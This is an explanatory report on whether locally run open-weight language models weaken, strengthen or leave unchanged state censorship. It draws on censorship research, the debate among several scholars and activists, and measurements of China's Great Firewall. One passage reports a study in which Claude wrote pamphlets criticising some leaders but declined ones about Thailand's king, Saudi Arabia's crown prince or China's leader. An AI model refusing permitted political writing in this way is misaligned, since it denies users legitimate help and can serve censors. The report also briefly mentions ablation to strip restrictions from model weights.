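# Locally run language models and state censorship

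## How states control information and what a locally run model is

A locally run language model is a text-generating program that runs entirely on the user's computer or phone. The user downloads it once, as a file, and can then use it without an internet connection. State censorship is a government's effort to limit what people within its reach can publish, find or say. Much of it now takes place on the internet, where almost every question a person asks passes through equipment that somebody else owns. Questions put to a locally run model bypass most of that equipment. People disagree about whether this weakens censorship, strengthens it or changes little.

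### Where a state can intervene

Older surveys sorted internet censorship by whether it took place on the user's machine, in the network, or on the server that holds the material. In *Censorship Chokepoints*, Zhang and Sastry (2025) argue that recent systems span these locations, and they look instead for the bottlenecks where control is most efficient. The bottlenecks that matter for language models are the network, the platform, the publisher, the device and the person.

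At the network level, states order internet providers to block or slow particular sites, or to cut the connection altogether. China's Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites, is the best-known example.

The Chinese state leaves much of the work of censorship to platforms, the companies that carry what users write, and can fine or close those that fail at it. To study this from the inside, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) set up their own social media site in China for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They installed standard forum software and asked the vendor's support staff how to satisfy the authorities. The staff advised two or three censors for every 50,000 users. From that ratio, the researchers estimated that Chinese internet firms employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, not counting those who worked for the government.

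*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes model developers as a new kind of intermediary. A social media company determines whether a user's post may circulate. A developer's role is closer to a publisher's, because it determines what a general-purpose system will write, translate or help to organise at all. This control is also harder for outsiders to observe. They can find and count deleted posts, but only the user who made the request sees a refusal.

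States can control the device itself, meaning the phone or computer. In 2015 South Korea required telecoms companies to install a filtering app on phones sold to people under 19. The Chinese video app YY, another of Zhang and Sastry's cases, checks chats against keyword lists on the user's own phone and sends any match to the company's server, along with the identities of the sender and receiver.

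A state can also control information by acting against people, whom it can identify, warn, question or imprison. Rules that tie online accounts to real names help it identify them. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) found that Chinese social media companies report selected users to the government, and that control often depends more on who is posting than on what the post contains.

### Fear, friction and flooding

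The political scientist Margaret Roberts divides censorship into three types by how it affects people. Fear is the threat of punishment, which leads people to censor themselves. Friction makes information slower, more expensive or more tedious to reach, but not impossible. Flooding buries unwelcome information under distracting material. In her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), Roberts said that the Chinese state mostly reserves fear for journalists, activists, academics and people with large online followings, and uses friction and flooding on everyone else, often without their noticing. Her team estimated that government workers flooded social media with about 448 million posts a year, written under assumed names to cheer for the government.

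Roberts compares friction to a tax, which explains how censorship that anyone can evade may still work on most people. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes a user's traffic through a server elsewhere, gets past the Great Firewall. Yet only 3–5% of urban residents said in surveys that they used one, and only half of urban internet users knew that the Firewall existed. People who knew of ways around it but did not use them mostly said that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear. Those who did get around it were richer, younger, better educated and more interested in foreign affairs.

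These figures are old, and people may under-report a habit that their government dislikes. But Roberts also checked them against the locations that regular Twitter users gave. About the same number listed mainland China as listed Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, although the mainland had around 100 times as many internet users.

Small inconveniences can lead many users to switch services. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) describes how China slowed Google's services after the company stopped filtering its search results in 2010. At one point, only about a quarter of requests to Gmail succeeded. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25% in 2010 to 3% in 2013, and many of the young people Roberts interviewed had moved to Chinese services without knowing that the government had caused the delays. The slowdown was probably not the only cause, since the state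 also blocked Google's unfiltered Hong Kong site and the Chinese search engine Baidu was a strong competitor.

Friction works less well when people suddenly want something badly or lose something they were used to. China blocked Instagram during the 2014 Hong Kong protests. Instagram use on the mainland fell overall, but Roberts and a co-author believe that people there downloaded millions of VPNs in response, and many went on to read Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, which they had been unable to reach for years. VPN use also rose for a few days after the 2015 explosions in the port of Tianjin. Roberts gave one reason in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with Farrell. She said that people who see a block can tell that the government has something to hide.

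### What Chinese censors remove first

In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested whether censors mainly delete criticism of the government or messages with *collective-action potential*, the capacity to help people organise together, whatever the message's political direction. They counted an event as having this potential if it involved a protest or an organised crowd offline, concerned someone who had mobilised people before, or touched on nationalist feeling of a kind that had already brought people onto the streets.

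The three researchers built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors reached them, then checked which had been removed. They collected about 11.4 million posts, found 87 sudden bursts of discussion within 85 topics, and traced each burst to a real event. For three events with potential for collective action, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei and protests in Inner Mongolia, censors removed about 80% of posts that took a side. For three sensitive policy topics without that potential, including the one-child policy and official corruption, they removed about 10%. In both groups, censors were no more likely to remove posts that criticised the state than posts that supported it. They even deleted posts about a false, non-political rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, which had set off a rush on shops in one province. Pornography and criticism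 of the censors did not fit the pattern, because censors removed both at a high rate all the time.

This design missed posts that websites held back before publication. In 2013 the team therefore ran the experiment for which they also built their own site. They opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own, randomly assigning each account to write for or against the government on a given kind of event. Writing about a collective-action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Whether a post supported or opposed the government made no detectable difference.

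Later researchers have narrowed the claim. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, noticed that many posts in the 2013 sample coincided with official campaigns inviting the public to criticise draft policies. Censors who allow criticism the state has asked for may be harsher on unsolicited criticism. Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, reviews studies from China and elsewhere in which regimes also suppressed criticism that would not have helped people coordinate. One of them, Shao's *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018), found that Chinese censors were more tolerant of complaints about performance than of challenges to the Communist Party's primacy. Preventing collective action seems to be a high priority for Chinese censors, but they do not appear to allow all other criticism.

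### Models, weights and file sizes

A language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it calculates a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?* (Stanley, 2025) uses the example "That movie was really", after which a model might give "amazing" a probability of 30%, "terrible" 28% and "disappointing" 3%. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A chatbot's answer takes some hundreds of these steps.

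The probabilities come from the model's *weights*, or parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the predictions fit a huge body of text. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Whatever the model can state about history or medicine is spread across the weights, as is any tendency to avoid a subject, rather than stored in documents that a user could open and read.

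Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let people use this *hosted model* only through a website or app. Others publish the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify such an *open-weight model*. A *local model* is an open-weight model running on the user's own device. Hugging Face, the American website from which many people download models, offered more than 1.9 million of them in August 2025, by Stanley's count.

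Whether a given model fits on a given device depends largely on the size of its file, which follows from simple arithmetic:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 8 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 gigabytes, which is more than many laptops can hold in working memory. At 4 bits per weight, the same model takes up 8 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 4 billion bytes, or 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop, many phones and the cheapest memory stick.

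*Quantization* stores each weight with fewer bits by rounding it to the nearest value those bits can represent. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 values, while four bits can represent only 16. Common methods divide the weights into small blocks and store a separate scale for each block, which makes files slightly larger than the formula gives. Rounding reduces quality somewhat, though Stanley notes that even a cut from 32 bits to 8 often does surprisingly little harm.

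The largest open-weight models are still too large to run on a laptop. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 gigabytes at 4 bits each. It uses only about 37 billion of them at each step, which reduces computation but not file size.

### One question by two routes

Suppose a student in China asks a hosted chatbot what happened in Beijing on 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. She types the question on a phone, where the keyboard, browser, operating system and any monitoring app may record it. Zhang and Sastry cite research on Chinese phone browsers that sent details of users' browsing to the companies behind them, even in private mode.

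The question then crosses the network. The connection is normally encrypted, so the internet provider cannot read the words. It can usually see which service she is contacting, when, and how much data passes, and it can block that service completely. A VPN would hide which service she is using, although the provider may recognise the VPN and block it.

The encryption ends at the company's servers. As Stanley points out, the provider of a cloud model can see the user's questions and uploaded documents. It can store them with the user's account details, and a government can demand the records. Hosted models also sit inside a *service layer*, the software that the provider puts around the model. A filter in this layer may stop the question before it reaches the model, or replace the answer afterwards. The model's training may also lead it to decline the question or recite an official line. Any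 answer returns to the user's phone over the same network.

Others can observe a local model's user when she obtains the file, before she asks it anything. A download leaves a record with her internet provider and the website that supplies the file, and either can refuse to serve her. Copying the file from a friend's memory stick leaves no trace on the network. Once she has the file, she can disconnect from the internet, and her own processor will run her question through the model's weights to produce an answer. No internet provider carries the question, and no company logs it or can suspend her account.

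The device and the developer remain points of control. Anything that monitors the device can still capture the text, and many chat programs save conversations to the disk, where a person who seizes the laptop can read them. The developer also keeps some influence, though less than before. Liu and colleagues distinguish restrictions in the service layer, which apply only to the provider's own service, from those in the weights, which are present in every copy. The student therefore avoids the provider's filters but still gets the effects of the model's training.

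Running a model locally also takes effort. She has to know that such models exist, choose one, and install the software to run it. Stanley cites Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the messaging app Signal, who said that people do not want to run their own servers. For example, nearly everyone could run an email server but uses Gmail or a similar service instead.

### What "defeating censorship" can mean

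People who say that a technology defeats censorship may mean quite different things. The most modest is that people learn forbidden facts, as when our student finds out about 1989. For this to happen widely, many people must want to ask. Talgatova observes that citizens of autocracies often do not use alternative information even when they can get it, perhaps because they do not doubt the official version.

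Coordination is harder to achieve. Joining a protest is dangerous if few others come, so people need some idea of what others know and are willing to do. Liu and colleagues, drawing on an older literature about revolutions, stress that *publicly observable* information creates these expectations. An answer on a private screen does not create them, because the student learns what happened but not how many of her classmates have asked the same question. A local model could help her draft a leaflet or plan a meeting, but she would still have to reach other people over a network, on a platform or in the street.

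The last possibility is that the state keeps control but pays more for it. Censorship through platforms is cheap for a government because companies hire the censors. A user can run a model on her laptop without going through a company, so officials who want to stop her must target the device or her directly, through required software, searches and arrests. Those measures take money and staff. People also notice them, and according to Roberts, censorship tends to provoke anger when people notice it. The government's costs could rise even if hardly anyone had learned a forbidden fact or joined a protest.

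## Three answers: local models weaken censorship, strengthen it, or change little

People who agree about how local models work disagree about how the models will affect censorship. Some expect them to weaken it, because users can question a model without a company or official watching. Others expect AI to strengthen it, because most people will get answers from a handful of models that governments can block or influence. A third group expects little to change, because states that control platforms and can identify users already control what worries them most.

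Hardly anyone holds just one of these views. Margaret Roberts and her frequent co-author Jennifer Pan, for example, offer arguments for more than one.

### The case that local models weaken censorship

Alex Gladstein is the chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which trains dissidents to use AI. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), he imagines a dissident planning a protest for the next day. If she asks a hosted chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude for help, her plans go to the company that runs it. The company may hand them to a government to stay in business in that country, or a spy or rogue employee may steal them. If she runs a model on her own laptop instead, the company never receives her plans, so nobody can demand them from it or steal them there.

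Gladstein also argues that hosted models generally require a credit card from a bank the company trusts, which excludes billions of people, especially under authoritarian governments. A local model requires no card. Gladstein's claim that "no one can stop you" from downloading one from a site like Hugging Face is too strong, however. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, according to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, so a user there needs another way to get the file, such as a VPN, a Chinese download site or a friend's memory stick.

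Gladstein's larger claim is that activists are short of staff and that AI can do some of the work. In *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, an earlier essay for the same journal, he compares the first chatbots to offline encyclopedias. He thinks the real change came in January 2026, when OpenClaw, open-source software that turns almost any model into a personal agent, became popular. An *agent* is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks, such as building a website or preparing a financial report, as well as answer questions. He says dissidents could now produce in hours, for ten or a hundred dollars, what used to take weeks or months and cost ten thousand or more. He has seen activists build apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely.

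If Gladstein is right, local models could weaken censorship even if nobody learned a forbidden fact from them, because activists already know what their government did but lack the staff an office would provide. Roberts sees a similar possibility. In Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, she observes that the Chinese state has largely crushed civil society over the past 15 to 20 years. AI might do some of the work of the lost organisations, such as searching government documents for evidence to use in court against a local government, without anyone having to meet in person.

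Gladstein calls local AI "the holy grail" but concedes that it is still in its early stages and cannot yet do all this. Anyone can run a small model on a phone, but he considers such models too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. In a June 2026 post on the social network Nostr, however, he reported that HRF and a partner company were running an uncensored model on about $4,500 of equipment. He said it could serve a dozen people and was extremely useful for research. He thought a wider expansion of freedom would become more realistic if ordinary people could download or privately use something close to the best models within 12 to 18 months.

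For now, HRF's successes are mostly evidence about hosted models. HRF (2026) reported in its newsletter that most teams at a hackathon it sponsored in January 2026 built their tools with Claude Code, Anthropic's hosted programming assistant. By June, graduates of HRF's training camps were using a hosted service with a "private" mode, designed so that the company running the model cannot read their data. Such a service offers some of the privacy of a local model without being limited to models that a laptop can run, but it needs an internet connection, which a state can cut.

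The dissident in Gladstein's example also "gets the word out before dawn", which she cannot do on a disconnected laptop. An agent that contacts people or books travel for her also needs a connection. The argument is therefore stronger for preparing a protest than for gathering a crowd.

Privacy does not guarantee an uncensored answer either. HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter* reported that people could run GLM-5.2, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, locally and privately, but warned that its answers might carry Communist Party propaganda. Zhang and Sastry accept Gladstein's main argument that filters in the network and on servers cannot reach a local model, but in their list of countermeasures to censorship they rate running models locally as hard to do and only moderately effective.

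Some people are willing to make the effort to run models locally. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum about local models, found members who valued privacy and offline access and resented what they saw as paternalistic refusals by hosted models. They also complained that open models generally lagged behind hosted ones. People who join such a forum are probably more patient with these drawbacks than most.

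Cameron Berg, who directs a nonprofit that studies AI cognition, expects models to affect a much larger group than activists. In the Wall Street Journal essay *AI Is Bound to Subvert Communism* (2026), he argues that a model has to learn how people weigh evidence and draw conclusions in order to predict the next words of an argument in philosophy or science. He concludes that models absorb the habits of free inquiry simply by training on human writing.

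Berg then compares local models with older ways of getting around censors. Radio Free Europe broadcast programmes to the Soviet bloc, and dissidents there passed typescripts from hand to hand. Neither the broadcasts nor the typescripts could answer questions or follow a person's train of thought, as a model can. Berg says the Great Firewall worked because the state controlled chokepoints such as websites, search engines and social media. He thinks models resist this kind of control because "the subversion happens inside private conversations".

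Berg's argument covers the most capable American models as well as local ones. He expects American models "deployed inside China" to have more effect than censored Chinese chatbots. But people normally use the leading American models through a company's servers, and China blocks ChatGPT. The provider of a hosted Chinese model can see users' conversations. Pan told Truex that she once asked DeepSeek about visiting a section of the Great Wall. When the answer mentioned Mao Zedong, the service deleted the entire chat, including the ticket prices and opening times she wanted.

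Berg's argument therefore depends on people having a model that is capable, private and easy to get, but a person in China can rarely have all three. DeepSeek's hosted chatbot is capable and easy to get, but the company can read the conversation. A small local model is private but less capable. The largest open-weight models are capable, and private when run locally, but they need expensive hardware.

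His claim that training produces free inquiry is also open to doubt, because a model built in a free country may still be reluctant to help with the requests that matter most to dissidents in repressive ones. AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, in which Anthropic's Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III but declined to write one about Thailand's king, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or China's leader.

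Berg also believes that China faces a dilemma, because a model trained to avoid the truth about politics will reason worse in general. He cites a study by researchers at Stanford and Princeton in which the gap between Chinese and Western models narrowed on less sensitive questions, and takes this as proof that censorship causes the poor answers. He may well be right, but the result also suggests that the damage is mostly limited to politics, which would let a state have a model that is both capable and censored. Roberts and Pan both say that Chinese models do very well at work unrelated to politics. Pan adds that nobody knows how often politics affects ordinary tasks, as it did when she asked about the Great Wall.

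### The case that models strengthen censorship

Roberts told Truex that AI has, at least for now, re-centralised information. Before cable television, a few broadcasters supplied most of what people watched, and critics complained that they had too much influence and could easily be co-opted. Roberts sees something similar in language models, because a few companies make the best ones and everyone seems to go to those for answers. China can block ChatGPT and other foreign models, then control those that remain. People with technical skills can find alternatives, but Roberts expects most people to use DeepSeek.

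This would make a censor's work considerably easier. Someone who reads only one answer about an event can't compare it with other accounts, and so is less likely to notice an omission than someone who reads ten websites. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*, an essay on AI and the media, cites a study of search users in early 2026 that suggests how quickly people can come to rely on a single answer. When a search engine displayed an AI-written summary, people clicked through to other sites 38% less often, and the share of searches that ended without a click rose from 54% to 72%. The essay, which is not mainly about authoritarian states, predicts that language models will have strong centralising effects.

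Roberts does not know how long the concentration will last, and she says more competition between companies could reverse it. She adds that models may also help people check information for themselves, which could make governments more accountable.

People who run a model locally don't need a hosted service, but they still depend on the few companies that can afford to train capable models. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), Stanley argues that whether language models favour freedom or authoritarianism depends partly on how many people can train new ones and on whether people can run them on their own hardware. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that the models which reach personal devices are smaller versions derived from the leading companies' flagship models. A government that can influence those companies before they publish the weights can influence what people later run at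 home.

Censorship built into a model can also influence people in other countries. Liu and colleagues point out that older forms of censorship mostly stopped at the border, because a regulator could force a domestic company to restrict its service but the technology itself carried no restriction. Restrictions in a model's weights go wherever the model is used, including into products that other companies build from it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, calls this "censorship leakage". For example, if a school in Nairobi builds a homework helper on a Chinese open-weight model, its pupils may get evasive answers about Tiananmen Square even though no official in Kenya or China had them in mind.

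A state may be able to shape a model without any influence over its developer. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang, Roberts and colleagues (2026) argue that governments affect models by controlling the media from which developers collect training text. Commercial models gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. The researchers conclude that states now have another reason to control the press, since its articles may influence models as well as readers.

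This can affect models from democracies too. Estonian researchers tested how well 60 models resisted Russian propaganda on 14 themes, according to HRF's newsletter. The most advanced model from Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, came 47th. The model may be poor at spotting false claims of any kind, so its low score alone does not show that Russian websites caused the problem.

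Ball and Hackemann extend the argument to the methods developers use to make models safe. The same training that makes a model withhold instructions for making a bomb can make it withhold information about a historical event. They compare three points at which a developer can intervene. Removing material from the training text has the deepest effect, because a model cannot produce information it never encountered unless someone supplies it later, but it requires enormous computing power and control of the whole training process. Further training of an existing model takes less computing power, and its effects last, although others can undo them. Hidden instructions and filters on a running service are the easiest to change and the most superficial.

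Running a model locally removes only these hidden instructions and filters. A government that wants downloaded models to keep following its political line has to make developers use the slower and more expensive methods. Ball and Hackemann worry that safety researchers keep improving those methods. A technique that stops criminals from removing a model's safeguards could also stop citizens from removing its political restrictions.

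The leakage argument depends on people abroad choosing a censored model over an uncensored one and leaving its weights unchanged. It also has little to do with control at home. A student in Chengdu who downloads a Chinese model may get the same official line she would have got from a Chinese website, in which case the state gains no new influence over her, even if the model extends its influence abroad.

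Governments can also use models to monitor people more cheaply. Roberts explains that before AI, a state had to recruit, train and supervise people to read posts and watch suspects, and those people sometimes had different aims from their employers. Software reduces both the expense and the dependence on human loyalty. Pan notes that a government relying on Chinese or American models for surveillance could lose them if Beijing or the companies cut off access. Open weights may protect against this by giving a police ministry the same independence that Gladstein wants for dissidents, since no one can withdraw a copy it has already downloaded.

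Pan doubts that governments are certain to gain. China had mass surveillance before language models existed, and models also generate much more text for officials to sort through. Cheaper monitoring of networks and platforms does not expose what a person types on a disconnected laptop, but it makes the person easier to catch when they send the result to someone else.

### The case that little changes

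Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, thinks China is unlikely to stop its companies from releasing open weights. Many observers have predicted that it will, because dissidents could use the weights against the Communist Party. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Webster argues that Chinese officials are confident, "probably justifiably", that they have the domestic internet under adequate control.

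Webster gives several reasons for their confidence. Anyone who goes online in China and posts on the large platforms passes through several layers of identity checks and surveillance. A dissident could use a model to write a manifesto, but she would have to reach people to mobilise them, and officials could probably trace her when she did. Chinese models also come with some political discipline built into their weights, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. Discontent too widespread for the police to contain, he writes, would threaten the Party with or without AI.

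Webster offers this as a hypothesis, formed in conversations with Chinese and foreign experts. His main evidence is that the government could stop companies from publishing weights, yet it let them release DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He infers that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He thinks cyberattacks or new biological weapons are more likely than dissent to change their minds.

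But the government may see some political danger and accept it for the benefits of open models, which Webster himself says include prestige, foreign users and pressure on American companies' prices. It may also be mistaken about the danger, particularly if few people have yet tried to use local models for politics. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing is moving towards free release for basic models, security reviews for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive ones. Such a policy would fit Webster's view quite well, because it would let ordinary people download the models they can run.

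The cost of hardware is a weaker argument because it applies only to the largest models. HRF served a dozen people with $4,500 of equipment, and smaller models run on machines that people already own. The price of the best model matters more to an activist who wants an agent to do the work of a whole office than to a student who wants to know what happened in 1989, provided that she can learn that from a small model.

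Webster's point about the weights applies only to some models. A user in China who obtains an American or French model avoids the restrictions that Chinese developers build in, though perhaps not the influence of Chinese state media on the training text. Users may also be able to change a Chinese model. Pan told Truex that once a company has published the weights, people can train the model further, or use *ablation*, which disables selected parts of it, to offset some of its political limits. She finds it encouraging that China has chosen open weights. If all Chinese models were closed and their makers obeyed the government, she said, it would be very hard to imagine people using them autonomously.

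This puts Pan closer to Gladstein than to Webster on the value of open weights. But she doubts that AI as a whole will favour citizens. She thinks no new technology is bound from the start to help either ordinary people or those with more power and resources. She recalls that many people called social media a "liberation technology" during the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. Social media helped people coordinate, but it did not bring the democratisation they expected. Its more lasting effect was to make information much easier to produce and spread, which divided audiences into many small groups.

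Pan expects AI to reduce the cost of producing information almost to zero, but people will have no more attention to give it. A dissident can use a model to write a hundred essays but still has to persuade someone to read one. For the same reason, Pan is less worried than many researchers about AI propaganda. Experiments show that models can persuade people who read their arguments, but she is unsure whether this will hold when many sources compete for the same readers.

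Getting attention is a problem mainly for people who want an audience. Pan's argument suggests that few people will ask a local model questions, but it does not show that the answers will fail to affect those who do, since they are already paying attention. Roberts's findings on VPN use support the expectation of low demand in ordinary times. They also show that demand can jump in a crisis, so a model that hardly anyone opens for a year might become popular in a week.

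Pan's remark that technology favours neither side in advance means that people cannot yet predict who will benefit, but the effects could still be large. Roberts describes a game of cat and mouse in which people learn what the government is watching and change their behaviour, and the government responds. Each side may cancel out the other's gains, leaving the balance roughly where it was. But people could still end up worse off because, as Roberts notes, evading surveillance gives governments a reason to introduce more of it.

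Webster argues that dissidents with open models probably could not threaten Party rule in China. Even if he is right, the models could still weaken censorship, because many Chinese people could learn about 1989 without endangering the Party. His argument may not apply to governments that have less control over platforms or cannot easily connect an account to a person.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from asking about different people. Gladstein is interested in activists, Roberts in where most of the public gets its answers, and Webster in whether anyone could threaten the Party. A local model could save an activist weeks of work while nearly everyone else used DeepSeek and the Party remained secure. Other parts of the disagreement depend on facts:

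1. Can people in censored countries get hold of a model? Gladstein assumes that nobody can stop a download. If filters block most downloads and people seldom pass on copies by hand, local models will help only those who prepare early or have good connections.

2. What can a model do on hardware that people already own? Berg needs one that can sustain a long and well-informed conversation, and Gladstein needs one that can run an agent. Webster's argument about cost becomes stronger if only the largest models are good enough.

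3. What do governments require of developers, and will they continue to allow open releases? Everyone who expects local models to matter assumes a supply of new ones. If China stopped releasing them, people could keep the copies they had, but those would gradually go out of date.

4. How much of a state's line is in the weights, and can an ordinary user remove it? Liu and colleagues expect restrictions to spread with each copy, while Pan expects users to offset some of them. Both could be right if experts can remove the restrictions but most people never try.

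5. Do models save more work for governments or for their opponents? Roberts can see benefits to both. The answer may differ between China, which already had an extensive surveillance system, and poorer states that could never afford one.

6. Can officials discover that someone is using a local model, and what will they do about it? Webster's point about tracing applies to people who try to mobilise others. It does not tell us whether the police can find someone who only asks questions at home.

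7. How many people will use a local model when a hosted one is easier, and will the answers change what they believe or do? Berg expects private conversations to change how people think. Roberts expects most people in China to use DeepSeek, and Pan doubts that more information will have much effect unless people pay attention to it.

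## Whether national internet filters can stop a model from being downloaded

China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, so a state can make it harder to download a model. But China's national filter does not cover Chinese websites that offer models, and anyone who gets past the filter once can download a model and keep it. A filter that keeps most people from reading foreign newspapers may therefore be much less effective at keeping them from getting local models.

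### How a national filter works

Filtering blocks selected sites, services or protocols while the rest of the network keeps working. Suppose that our student in China tries to open huggingface.co. Her browser must first look up the site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS). These lookups traditionally travel unencrypted. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) explains that the Great Firewall detects lookups of forbidden names and replies with a false address. The true answer still arrives, but usually too late, because the firewall is closer to the student than the DNS server is.

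If her browser gets the right address anyway, the filter can discard everything she sends there. This is crude, since many websites may share one address and the block makes all of them unreachable. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (Wendzel, Volpert and colleagues, 2025) lists such overblocking among the drawbacks of censorship, along with spending on equipment and staff, and lost public trust.

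The filter can also block a site when the browser opens an encrypted connection, because the opening message normally gives the site's name in plain text. When the Great Firewall detects a forbidden name, it sends both the browser and the website forged messages that make them close the connection. It then blocks further attempts between the two for a minute or more. Encryption hides the rest of the visit, including which model the student requests, so the firewall can't easily block one model on Hugging Face and allow the others.

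She may then use a proxy, a server abroad that fetches pages for her. Filters pick out likely proxies by their traffic patterns, which can be recognisable even when the traffic is encrypted. The censor can also test a suspected server by *active probing*, which means contacting it to check whether it responds as a proxy would. According to *CensorLess* (2026), China, Iran and Russia all analyse traffic to find proxies, but only China is known to probe them.

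A filter can also throttle a connection, slowing it without cutting it. Zhang and Sastry point out that users find throttling hard to tell from ordinary network trouble.

A government that wanted to stop every possible download of a model would have to accept constant disruption like that seen in China on 20 August 2025. That day, the Great Firewall cut off all traffic on port 443, which secure websites use. GFW Report, a group that studies the firewall, described massive disruption and called the event anomalous.

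### How researchers measure filtering, and what they miss

The Great Firewall inspects traffic in both directions, so a researcher in the United States can test whether a site is blocked by sending a request that names it to a server in China and watching for a forged reply. GFWatch does this for DNS. Hoang and colleagues built GFWeb to do it for web connections, and tested more than a billion domain names between February 2022 and September 2023. Censored Planet covers many countries and infers blocking from how public servers in them behave, but it can test only a limited number of sites without overloading other people's machines.

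Tests run from outside China miss some of the sites that its national firewall blocks. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib et al., 2025) tested 10,000 popular sites and found that the firewall blocked about 479 when requests came from inside China, but only 411 when they came from abroad. The 68 sites that outside tests missed included Google and Docker, from which programmers download software.

Researchers can instead measure filtering from inside the country. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) relies on volunteers who run its app on their own connections. China began blocking OONI's website in July 2023, and OONI recorded a large and lasting drop in measurements from the country. ICLab measures through commercial VPNs to avoid putting volunteers at risk, but China restricts VPNs too. Many academic teams rent servers in Chinese data centres, where filtering may differ from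 filtering on home connections.

IODA, a monitoring project at Georgia Tech, watches for whole networks dropping off the internet. It can detect a shutdown, but not a block on a single website.

Tests for internet censorship mostly check whether a connection to a given domain opens. A successful connection does not show that a file of several gigabytes would download, particularly as large sites often serve their pages and files from different domains. To find out, someone would have to download the whole file over several ordinary internet connections.

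### What recent studies found

The Great Firewall has kept up with changes in web protocols. QUIC, a newer protocol, carried over 30% of web requests in 2024, by one estimate. It encrypts even the opening message, but anyone who intercepts it can work out the key. In *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China*, Zohaib, Zao and colleagues found that the firewall had been decrypting these messages since 7 April 2024 to read the site's name.

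From October 2024 to January 2025, researchers sent requests for about seven million domain names from ten machines in Beijing to a server in the United States. China's firewall blocked 58,207 of the names at least once. It blocked connections most reliably in the early morning and missed more during the day, probably because decryption takes so much computing power. It missed even more when the researchers sent extra QUIC traffic through it.

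This weakness makes few blocked websites reachable, because the firewall keeps separate blocklists for DNS and for older kinds of web connection. More than 46,000 of the names on the QUIC list were also on the list for ordinary encrypted connections. A visit usually begins with a DNS lookup and an older kind of connection, so the firewall can normally block it at either step before the browser uses QUIC.

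China's filtering also varies by region. In August 2023, people in Henan province began reporting that they could not open websites that worked elsewhere in China. Wu and colleagues rented servers there and tested 227 million domain names a week between December 2023 and March 2025, apart from a gap of about seven months. Henan's own filter blocked 4.2 million names at some point during the tests, while the national firewall blocked 741,542. Much of the difference came from broad rules, such as one that blocked every name ending in .com.au.

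Henan's filter was also badly made. It recognised forbidden names only in packets with the shortest header, and just 19% of encrypted web packets on an American university network had a header that short. If traffic in Henan was similar, the filter missed about four-fifths of the connections it was supposed to stop.

The researchers could measure only one internet provider in Henan, and they found no provincial filter in six other Chinese cities. A network engineer told Radio Free Asia (2025) that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had run similar systems for at least four years, but nobody has confirmed this by measurement. The national firewall inspects only traffic that crosses the border, but Henan's filter also inspects traffic to other provinces, so a province could use such a filter to block a Chinese model hub that Beijing allows.

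In September 2025 a hacktivist group published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge Networks, which sells internet filtering systems, and from a related research laboratory. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018. The Jamestown Foundation describes Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, as a device that telecoms companies can install to scan, filter or block almost all of a country's internet traffic. Additional software lets security agencies search for VPN users and issue new blocking rules.

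The Chinese company Geedge Networks has supplied systems to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) lists test projects in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu. The link to the Great Firewall became clearer in 2026, when *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* reported that a working copy of Geedge's gateway, built by researchers, shared some of the firewall's quirks. Cimpanu's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* (2026) reports that the researchers identified the gateway as one of the firewall's three known filtering systems. Other countries can therefore now buy much of the technology China uses, even if they lack its engineers.

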